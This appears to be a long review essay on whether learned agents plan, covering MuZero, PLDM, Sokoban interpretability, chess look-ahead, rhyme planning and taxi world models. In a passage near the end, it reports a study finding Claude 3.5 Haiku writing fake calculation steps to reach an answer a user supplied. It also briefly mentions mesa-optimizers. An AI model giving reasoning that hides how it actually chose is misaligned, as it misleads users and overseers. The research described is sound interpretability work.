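All these agents faced the tasks they had trained on. The usual argument for a planner is that it can cope when the goal or the surroundings change, as the hospital robot did when the staff asked for quiet. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), using 23 datasets of movement in simple simulated buildings, with actions and images but no rewards. LeCun co-wrote the paper, and the planner uses his JEPA design.

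The planner, called PLDM, encodes the current view and the goal as lists of numbers. It then tries out many sequences of actions in its learned predictor and picks the one with the lowest cost,

Σ ‖goal − predicted state at step t‖,

where the sum runs over the planned steps. The planner replans as it goes.

Four of its competitors were goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input. A fifth, HILP, is also model-free. It learns a representation of the building in which the distance between two places matches the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any given direction within that representation.

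The first building had two rooms with a door between them, and the agent always had to reach a point in the other room.

| Method | Good data | No recorded trip through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (PLDM) | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| Goal-conditioned policies | 86.0–96.4% | 8.4–26.3% |

With 3 million steps of good data, the planner performed worst of the methods tested. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from recordings of skilful behaviour because it learns only what actions do, whereas the other methods learn how to reach a goal.

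The planner compared much better with the other methods when the data were poor. With only a few thousand steps of data, it succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method. It also learned well from random movement, as HILP did. The goal-conditioned policies did badly on that data, probably because they train on pairs of places from the same recording, and an agent moving at random never gets far from where it started, so the pairs don't include distant goals.

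But when no recording went through the door, HILP still succeeded every time, while the planner failed about two times in three. So an agent can join pieces of experience without a planner, although people often present this as the special strength of planning.

Next, Sobal and colleagues changed the goal to avoiding a pursuer, without further training. For the planner, they only had to reverse the sign of the cost, so that it favored distance instead of closeness. For HILP, they reversed the direction of travel. The planner escaped more often than HILP. They left out the goal-conditioned policies, which can only take a destination as a goal, so the test compared the planner only with HILP.

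The agents learned from random movement in 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes and then had to navigate mazes they had never seen. The planner succeeded reliably even after training on only five mazes, while all five model-free methods did poorly, and did worse the more a maze differed from those in training. The mazes weren't too hard for these methods, since every method solved at least 97% of trials when it trained and tested on a single maze.

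This may be because a predictor can learn a local rule. A wall stops the agent the same way wherever it is, so five mazes contain plenty of examples, but the best route to a goal depends on the whole layout, and five layouts give a policy very little to generalise from. The planner's network probably helped too, since it applies the same small calculation at every point on the maze grid. Forty layouts is also very few by modern training standards, and the experiment can't rule out that a policy trained on 100,000 mazes would do much better.

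The planner took 13.4 seconds to complete a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for a typical policy. At 67 milliseconds per step, the planner is still fast enough for a delivery robot. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent was a point moving around a floor plan, and that the results may not apply to physical robots.

Some evidence comes from real robots. In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, then trained an action-conditioned predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories that hadn't contributed any data used it to plan how to pick up objects and put them somewhere else, and they succeeded in 65–80% of attempts. Planning each action took about 16 seconds. People also had to supply pictures of intermediate goals, such as the gripper holding the cup, which divided the task into short stages, so the robots didn't have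 to work out a long plan.

Hamrick and colleagues had found much weaker transfer. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then tested it in new ones. Search with the learned model helped only slightly. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the model, the agents did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. They point out that search using the policy and values won't work well in a new maze unless these carry over to it, but if they do, it's unclear why the agent needs a model.

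This puzzle applies less to PLDM because it has no learned policy or value function that could be wrong, only a measure of distance from the goal. That measure works for reaching a point in a small maze, but it would work poorly in chess, where a position closer to checkmate doesn't necessarily look more like checkmate.

### How planning goes wrong

More search made performance worse in several of these experiments. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained MuZero agents run up to 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points. In new Pac-Man mazes, performance rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the perfect simulator, the decline didn't start until 3,125 simulations, so the learned predictor caused some of the decline but not all of it.

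The rest came from the value function. In one test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action. Sokoban gives the agent five choices, so a search of five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The agents did far worse this way than when they just followed their policy, even with a perfect simulator. MuZero had rarely taken the bad actions in training, so it had never learned how bad they were, and a search that tries every action will find whichever bad action has the highest estimate.

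He and colleagues looked for the same weakness in the predictor. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of their three tasks and compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions were very accurate for one or two steps, but the errors grew steadily with each further step, even for actions that MuZero itself would choose.

The errors were larger for other actions, and the less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the result. This matters because planning is only useful if it finds something better than what the agent already does. He and colleagues also took models from early in training and used them to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, the early models' evaluations were badly wrong. An agent can't find a much better policy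 by planning with a model that doesn't predict better results from it.

They then removed the policy's influence, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value function's estimates with the results of simulated random play. This search worked with the true rules, but with the learned model it did much worse at balancing the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. When they restored the policy's influence, planning with the learned model beat the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than planning with the true rules did, and it didn't beat the policy in Breakout.

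So MuZero's policy both saves time and keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is fairly accurate. In the earlier example, the search did not further explore the action with a policy probability of 0.02, which hurts if the action was brilliant but helps if the model had merely overrated it. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mostly by giving the network a richer way of representing policies and values, and that it supports rather little planning in the ordinary sense. However, they tested only small tasks, and MuZero's record in Go suggests that search helps it play well there.

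### Whether learned models are to blame

Practitioners often conclude from results like these that learned models suffer from accumulating errors and model-free methods don't. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replies that theory doesn't support this. A standard result says that if a model is slightly wrong about each step, its error in predicting a policy's total reward is at most

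V / (1 − γ) × (average error per step),

where V is the largest possible total reward and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent effectively looks 100 steps ahead, and 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The error can therefore build up in proportion to the length of the task, and no faster. Almost every method that learns from single steps has at least this much accumulation. When the aim is to find a good policy and not just to evaluate one, popular model-free methods often have guarantees that depend on the square of the length, which would be 10,000 here.

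Jiang suspects that the real problem is how people train their models. The theorem applies only if the model gets the probabilities of the next state right. In practice, designers often have the model output a single prediction and penalise its distance from what happened, for instance pixel by pixel. If the hospital door is open half the time and shut half the time, the prediction with the smallest average error is a blurred picture of a half-transparent door. The model then has to predict what will happen when the robot drives at a door that doesn't exist. Jiang cites earlier work in which models trained on pixels produced configurations that were impossible in the real system.

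A distance penalty works when similar states have similar values, as in the linear control problems that engineers often study. It fails when a tiny difference in the image greatly changes the state's value, as with a lock that is one pixel wide.

MuZero predicts only rewards and similar quantities instead of pixels, but Jiang shows that this can fail too. In a hospital version of his counterexample, a lift takes the robot to floor A or floor C at random. The ward is to the left on A and to the right on C, so a robot that checks the floor always succeeds. In a false model of this hospital, the lift always goes to a floor B, where either turn leads to the ward half the time.

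Suppose the recorded robot turned at random. The true model samples a random floor and predicts a reward of 0 or 1, which is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. The false model always predicts 0.5, so its error is only 1/4. Training would therefore select the false model, even with unlimited data. Yet the false model implies that checking the floor is useless, when checking would double the robot's success rate.

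This can't happen when every action has a fixed result, but even then the method can need a huge amount of data. If a recorded robot turned left or right at random 20 times, a given turn at a given step appears in about half the recordings, while a given sequence of 20 turns appears in about one in a million. A model that learns the result of each step can learn from recordings that cover the individual turns, but Jiang proves that a model trained only to predict rewards along whole sequences may need recordings that cover the sequences themselves. That fits with what He and colleagues found, since MuZero's recordings contain mostly the sequences it tends to choose.

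Jiang's argument is a good answer to the claim that predictors are inherently worse than model-free methods over long tasks, but it is less reassuring about planning. The theorem averages the model's error over the situations that the chosen policy would actually visit, and Jiang sets aside how a planner should treat its own uncertainty when it chooses. Since search favours plans whose value the model overestimates, a planner is likely to end up in situations where the model is wrong. A better loss function helps only if the data cover those situations. Otherwise the designers have to keep the planner close to the agent's past behaviour, as MuZero's policy does, which limits how much any one round of planning can improve on that behaviour.

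## What inspection finds inside networks trained without a planner

A network with no built-in planner has no search that researchers can switch off, but it may still have learned to plan during training. Its behaviour often doesn't reveal whether it plans. The two hospital robots, for example, made the same choices, though one checked a threshold and the other added up both routes. Researchers therefore record a network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) and look for plans in them.

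### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads some fact off the activations. A typical study has four steps:

1. The researchers pick a concept, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. They run the agent through many games and record its activations and what it later did.
2. They train a probe on these records. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score.
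3. They train another probe on the agent's raw input. If it does equally well, the activations may add nothing to what the agent sees, and the probe may be doing the predicting itself.
4. They change the activations, often by adding wₖ to g, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Suppose g is (2, 1), the weights for "left" are (1, 0) and the weights for "never" are (0, 1.5). The scores are 2 and 1.5, so the probe predicts "left". Adding the weights for "never" turns g into (2, 2.5). The scores become 2 and 3.75, so the probe now predicts "never". If the network uses this information, the agent should stop pushing the box left. If the agent pushes the box left anyway, the probe has probably found something that the network doesn't use. Researchers also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter behaviour.

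These methods can turn up four kinds of thing, which form a ladder:

| Finding | What it would be in the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| A represented present state | Some activations show that the door is locked |
| A represented future | Some activations show that the robot will take corridor B |
| A transition rule | Part of the network computes that driving at a locked door gets the robot nowhere |
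| A comparison of alternatives | The network computes 9 minutes for A and 6 for B, and the smaller number decides the action |

A network plans only when it compares alternatives. Representing the present involves no prediction, although much of the debate about whether language models have world models, including tests with street maps and planetary orbits, starts with such representations. A network can also represent the future without planning, just as a robot with a memorised route represents its next turn. Even a transition rule might serve another purpose, such as estimating the time of arrival.

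### A network that plays Sokoban

The most thorough work is on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like planning in general.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network using only rewards on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one moment to the next. Its memory is a stack of grids laid out like the board, so each square has its own set of numbers. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

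After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour and looked for three signs of it. The network generalised to unfamiliar layouts, losing only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven boxes. It learned well from only 10,000 levels. It also did better with more time, solving about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start.

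The gain from waiting is the strongest of these signs of planning, since the robot with the two-line card would not benefit from extra time. But a network could also use that time to refine a guess by rules of thumb, without predicting any consequences.

### Arrows on the floor

Bush and colleagues used two probes to examine a network of this kind. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. The other predicted whether a box would leave the square again and in which direction. Each probe had 160 weights and used only the 32 activations belonging to that square. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw view of the board.

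Drawn on the board, the predictions look like arrows leading from boxes to targets. Other probes, which tried to predict the agent's move at each step from one to ten steps ahead, barely beat their baseline, so the network seems to store routes rather than a sequence of moves.

The arrows also change from tick to tick. They start next to boxes and targets and grow towards each other, often for several boxes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which explores forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they followed a longer route that left the corridor free. In other levels, two boxes had arrows to the same target until one set of arrows changed to a different target.

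A test with corridors measured how quickly this happens. Each level had one box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. Every four extra squares therefore took about one more step, as one would expect if information had to travel back from the far end before the agent moved.

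Bush and colleagues then changed the arrows in 200 levels they had built so that the agent could walk a short or a long way round. They added activations for "never" along the short way and for an arrow at the start of the long way. The agent took the long way and still solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. After random changes, it did so in about 30% of cases, with very large variation. When they tried to redirect a box instead of the agent, the success rates were 56–81%, against 4–32% for random changes.

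The more impressive test made the agent play better. The fully trained agent failed all 200 levels in another set with blocked corridors unless it had time to wait. Writing in the arrow that a longer search would have produced let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. This would be hard to explain if the arrows were only a by-product of some other process.

The network was less reliable at revising its plans. When a wall appeared across a planned route, the arrows changed to a new route. When a wall vanished and opened a shortcut, the arrows changed in three of the paper's five examples. The network also drew routes for boxes in levels where the researchers had removed the agent, but in some of these levels the arrows later faded.

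### How the network draws the arrows

Bush's study established that the network's representation of the future guides its behaviour, and suggested that the network also performs a search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind this in the weights of a similar network.

They found that they didn't need probes to see the plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid covering the board, and 59 of them store routes. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. When the researchers erased what these channels remembered from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. (They couldn't interpret 21 of those 37, so their account of the network is incomplete.)

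The network builds a route in four ways:

- It places short stubs of path beside boxes, targets and the agent.
- It extends them. If a box will move right from one square, a small set of weights activates the "right" channel at the next square along. Other weights, which are weaker, add turns. One set works forward from boxes and another backward from targets.
- It prunes them. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing and spread back along it until it disappears.
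- It chooses between them. Where paths in different directions leave the same square, each suppresses the others, and the strongest survives.

The weights that extend paths encode where each move leads, and the negative numbers at walls mark impossible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues describe both as parts of a transition model. This is the third kind of finding on the ladder, and it comes from a network that nobody trained to predict anything about the board.

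The best evidence that the network compares paths comes from a level built with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in the network at first, and then the slightly stronger one shut down the other. Removing the connections between the two directions left both routes active.

An earlier paper from largely the same team, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and select the best. It did find a plan that drove the agent's behaviour, and its probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But it found no number that represented how good a whole plan was, and the benefit of waiting didn't track how many positions a standard search program had to examine. The later result probably differs because the network compares pieces of path square by square, so there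 was no whole-plan score to find.

This seems to count as planning, though that depends on how crude a comparison of paths can be. The strength of a path reflects whether it leads to a target or runs into a wall, which is a kind of prediction, and the stronger path determines the action. But the network doesn't estimate how much reward each path would bring, and has no obvious way to represent a plan that is feasible but slightly worse than another.

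Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues had warned training might produce. The network does search for routes from boxes to targets, but the term tends to suggest a system with general aims of its own. This network is small, with 1.29 million parameters, and its only task is pushing boxes.

### Pacing to gain time

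The 2024 Sokoban study also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. The accuracy of the plan, measured by how well it matched later moves, rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments without circling. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retraining the network with a low-penalty "wait" action replaced much of the circling with waiting.

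So model-free training had produced a network that uses extra moves for computation, which is roughly what the complexity results suggest a compact policy must do on hard problems. The agent could follow simple zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide, but it failed at 16 however long it waited. The later study found a possible reason, which is that long paths seem to fade inside the network before they connect. When the team strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board.

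### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much stronger network, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without Leela's tree search. This network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

The researchers slightly altered tactical chess puzzles so that the best move changed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into Leela's run on the original. This had little effect for most squares, but it did unusual damage to Leela's choice of move at the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Leela's first move therefore depended on information stored at a square that would only matter two moves later. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple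 probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy.

This shows that the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in certain positions, and they don't show that it compares possible continuations. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also gives evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, which is a step towards comparing them. But the look-ahead varied greatly between positions, so it probably isn't a general procedure that the network runs on every move.

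*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that what the network has learned about which moves are usually good can override its look-ahead, so a network can contain a useful calculation without using it to choose a move. The paper suggests that the same conflict may affect the searchless chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

Leela's network is also a doubtful example of a network trained without a planner, since it learned from games that Leela played with search. The Sokoban network learned from rewards alone, so it is better evidence that model-free learning can produce planning.

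### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, the model wrote a line that led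 naturally to "green".

Here too, the model represents a future word, and that representation affects its behaviour. The model may be comparing the two candidate words, since both are active at once, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that it predicts the line each word would lead to. The model might just favour the word with the stronger association.

Several groups have since looked for the same thing in open models, with mixed results. They distinguish forward planning, in which representing the rhyme word early helps the model produce it later, from backward planning, in which the chosen word also shapes the words before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found a clear signal at the line break only in the largest model of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families. In models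 from both families with up to 8 billion parameters, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran the most informative test of backward planning. They changed the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models, and in the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. They then gave those earlier words to an unaltered model and had it finish the line. If the altered model had chosen the words to lead to its new rhyme, the unaltered model should usually have ended on that rhyme too. Instead, it ended on the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because they tested only couplets that the models had already rhymed successfully. Even so, the earlier words apparently did little to set up the new rhyme.

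*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings on much smaller open models, reports the most negative result. Changing activations at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of seven test settings, across 8,640 generated lines. Changing them just before the rhyming word worked almost every time, but the effect was gone six words later, and a plan should last longer than that. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they reach it.

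*Planning or Improvisation?* doesn't conclude that Anthropic was wrong. An earlier version claimed a refutation, but its reviewers persuaded the writers to say "not recovered" instead. The paper estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger, and the plan might take a form that these tools can't detect. Anthropic itself found features for the planned word in only about half of its poems. The evidence fits the view that larger models prepare a rhyme in advance, but gives much weaker support to the view that they build the whole line around it.

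### Can probes be trusted?

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In the Sokoban work, for example, a probe for which box the agent would move next predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 74% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). But changing the activations it relied on altered the agent's action as intended only 5.5% of the time. The probe for box directions scored 86%, and interventions based on it worked 49% of the time, or 82.5% if success means that at least one of the three other directions worked. These tests used hard levels, and their lower success rates are a reason for caution about the very high rates on Bush's hand-made levels.

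A failed intervention can mislead too. Interventions using the probe for the agent's own movements succeeded only 20.7% of the time, even by the generous count, which suggested that the network barely used this information. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the relevant channels directly, the rate rose to 53.2%. They explain that the probe had also put weight on channels that were only correlated with movement. A negative result may therefore mean that the researchers changed the wrong part of the network, which is one reason to be cautious about the failed rhyme experiments.

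### Does the architecture invite search?

The Sokoban network's designers did not program a search procedure, but they gave it a memory laid out like the board, the same rules at every square, and several rounds of computation before each move. Extending a path from square to square is a natural thing for such a network to learn.

The comparisons in Guez and colleagues' paper partly support this objection. A recurrent network without the grid solved only 74% of levels and gained nothing from extra time. But two networks that process each board in a single pass solved 96% and 92%, so repeated computation isn't essential to good performance. Networks whose structure imitated a planning algorithm did worse, at 56%, 57% and 84%. Building in that structure evidently helped less than using a flexible grid.

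Bush's team and the 2024 Sokoban study also report signs of plans in a single-pass residual network, and Bush's team has preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man. The language models have no internal board, though the findings there are weaker. Bush and colleagues say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains open. Sokoban especially suits bidirectional search because it has obvious places to start at both ends, which few tasks outside puzzles have.

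### Plans or patterns?

The remaining objection is that a network may have learned many patterns that look like a plan when someone draws arrows on them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general method.

For the Sokoban network, the distinction between patterns and search is less sharp than it sounds. "If a box moves right from here, mark the next square" is a pattern, but a textbook search program also consists of rules this simple, and the way they combine makes it a search. The network's combination of rules still works on levels unlike those in training, including levels with extra boxes, larger boards, new walls or no player. It sometimes misses a new shortcut, and it breaks down on long zig-zags. The network therefore seems to use a real but limited search procedure,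 adapted to the levels it trained on.

Chess and rhyme are harder to judge because nobody has described the mechanism in comparable detail. Leela's look-ahead could be a general procedure that only sometimes applies, or a stored set of common tactical sequences that includes the future squares. A probe could decode the next move correctly in either case.

These findings show that model-free training sometimes produces internal planning, which refutes the claim that only designers can build a planner into an agent. They don't show that competence requires internal planning. To support that claim, researchers would have to examine many competent networks on hard tasks and find planning in all of them. So far, they have mostly examined networks that already behaved as if they planned.

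### What behaviour leaves open

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the future actions of explicitly planning, implicitly planning and non-planning agents, both from each agent's internal computations and by simulating the agent in a learned model of its environment. The plans of the explicit planners were much more informative than the activations of the other agents. Predictions of actions based on plans were also more robust to a poor learned model than simulations were, but the results for predicting events were mixed.

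An explicit planner has a practical advantage here because its designers know where the plan is. Researchers took years to find out which channels to read in the Sokoban network. Now that they know, they can follow its plan directly, so the gap that Chung and colleagues measured may partly reflect how little anyone understood implicit planners at the time.

Theorems show that a model of the environment can be recovered from an agent's choices alone, but not whether the agent uses that model. Inspecting the network can show this. In the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a path doesn't depend on its length. The network extends every path by a few squares per tick, and the shorter of two routes usually wins because it connects first. When they set up a case in which the longer route connected first, the agent took it. An observer who knew only that the agent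 usually takes the shorter route, and that its training penalised every step, would wrongly conclude that it compares the routes' lengths.

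## Language models as predictors and as agents

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can be prompted to generate a prediction in words of what will happen. It can also choose the next move, so one network can serve as a predictor or as a policy.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. Zhu points out that when the text records somebody acting, this single objective teaches the model both a policy, π(a | h, g), and a predictor that takes the action as an input, p(o′ | h, a, g). Suppose a hospital log reads "Medicine for the ward. Lock on. Entered B. Arrived after 6 minutes." The model learns the policy by learning to predict "Entered B", and the predictor by learning to predict "Arrived after 6 minutes". If the log gave the arrival time before "Entered B", the model would learn which action leads to a given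 result.

Ordinary text describes many actions and their consequences, so a model can learn a lot from pretraining on it. But Zhu warns that pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long interactions.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and with rewards for answers that people like or that a program can check. This makes it a policy whose actions are words, commands or mouse clicks. It can still predict what would happen if a robot drove at a locked door. So a language model used as an agent contains some kind of predictor almost by construction, but how accurate that predictor is and whether the agent uses it when acting are open questions.

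### Problems with putting a predictor in charge

A perfect predictor of skilled agents can still be a poor agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons for this, neither of which goes away with a larger model or more data of the same kind.

One is the "auto-suggestive delusion", which earlier researchers had already analysed. It arises when the agents in the data knew something that the data leave out. Suppose the door in corridor A is locked on half of all days, and a model learns from a year of footage of human porters. The porters had a notice, not visible in the footage, of when the door would be locked, and they entered A only on days when it was open. The model therefore correctly learns that anyone who enters A arrives in 4 minutes. A robot that plans with this model but doesn't have the notice will compare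 4 minutes for A with 6 for B, and take A every day. Its trips will average 6.5 minutes, which is longer than if it always took B. The model treats the robot's choice of A as evidence that the door is open, but that inference is valid only for someone who has the notice.

Language models can do something similar with their own words. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that can't identify the author of a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then treats that guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the claim with more confidence.

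The other problem is "predictor-policy incoherence", in which an agent acts as if somebody less competent will make its later decisions. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and anything else loses. If a model learns from players who choose at random, 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the games in its training data are won after a diamond start, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 are won after a heart start. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond. Asked to play like a winner, the model will therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow that diamond with two more and win.

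Retraining the model on its own successful games fixes this. The model now always follows a first diamond with two more, so games that start with a diamond always win, and each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite task of this kind, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action.

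Their experiments used very small models. They trained one on every possible game of tic-tac-toe, then asked it to play like a winner against a random opponent. Its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. In another task, the model learned from experts who knew a padlock's full code, then had to open the padlock without knowing part of the code. Retraining greatly reduced its false confidence that it had set the secret switches correctly, but it still opened the lock only about 17% of the time, because retraining couldn't provide the missing part of the code.

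Developers routinely train assistants on their own outputs, so both problems are probably milder in the models people use than in raw text predictors.

### When written reasoning is planning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. This matters for planning because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. By writing more tokens, it can do more computation on a hard problem, such as the fire officer's list of door rules, and it can use its earlier text as notes.

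If the hospital robot ran on a language model, it might write, "A takes 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 minutes. B takes 6. I'll take B." As long as this text determines the choice, the model meets the full definition of planning, because it considered two candidates, predicted the outcome of each, and chose by comparing the predictions. It did this without a hand-written search procedure or a separate predictor.

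Other reasoning that looks just as thoughtful doesn't qualify:

- "The lock is on, and the rule for that is to take B" recalls a rule without predicting anything.
- "Through B, up the lift, left at the desk" is a plan, but the model hasn't compared it with another.
- A long calculation of a drug dose is reasoning, but it has nothing to do with choosing between actions by their consequences.

An agent doesn't have to predict the result of an action if it can try the action and learn from what happens, as programming agents do when they run their code.

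The proviso is the harder problem, because the text may have little to do with how the model chose. Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the rhyme study at Anthropic, also found Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoning backwards. They gave it a calculation it couldn't do, along with an answer the user had supposedly found. The model wrote out steps as if calculating, but had chosen an intermediate number to produce the user's answer. A model could likewise settle on corridor B first, then invent 9 minutes for A to justify the choice.

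Researchers can test for this by editing the text. If they change the 9 to a 5 and let the model continue, a model that relies on the comparison should switch to A. If it still picks B, it was choosing some other way. The test only covers what the model wrote down, though, and a network might also compare alternatives in its activations without writing anything.

### Good directions from a bad map

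A model can plan well only if its predictions are good, and some of the best-known tests suggest that networks trained on sequences learn much less about the world than their performance implies. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or southwest. The networks had the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, and learned by predicting the next token, but they saw no ordinary text.

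The networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. They produced valid routes between new pairs of origin and destination 96–99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of pairs.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether each turn is legal is too easy a test. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move over 99% of the time without using any information about the board. They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both (the "compression" test). If two routes lead to different places, it should identify continuations that are possible from only one of them (the "distinction"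 test).

They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, but always left a valid route to the destination.

| Trained on | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips, no detours | 1% of turns forced | 10% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
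| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

A typical shortest-path training trip had about 38 turns. If the test trips were similar, forcing 1% of turns would affect roughly three trips in ten, about the share that failed. So the network apparently failed most of the time after a single wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone didn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

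Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and came to a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they substituted a random intersection.

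The network encoded a transition rule, or where each turn leads, as well as its present position. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

They attribute the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position, even though its map is good. The network represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the representations interfere with each other. The signal for the current position weakens when the taxi has driven for a long time and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training but often happens after detours. The network then confuses one intersection with another. This is often harmless, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar representations.

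The explanation is convincing for illegal turns, but it doesn't fully explain the failures with detours. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position signal, the share of ordinary test trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

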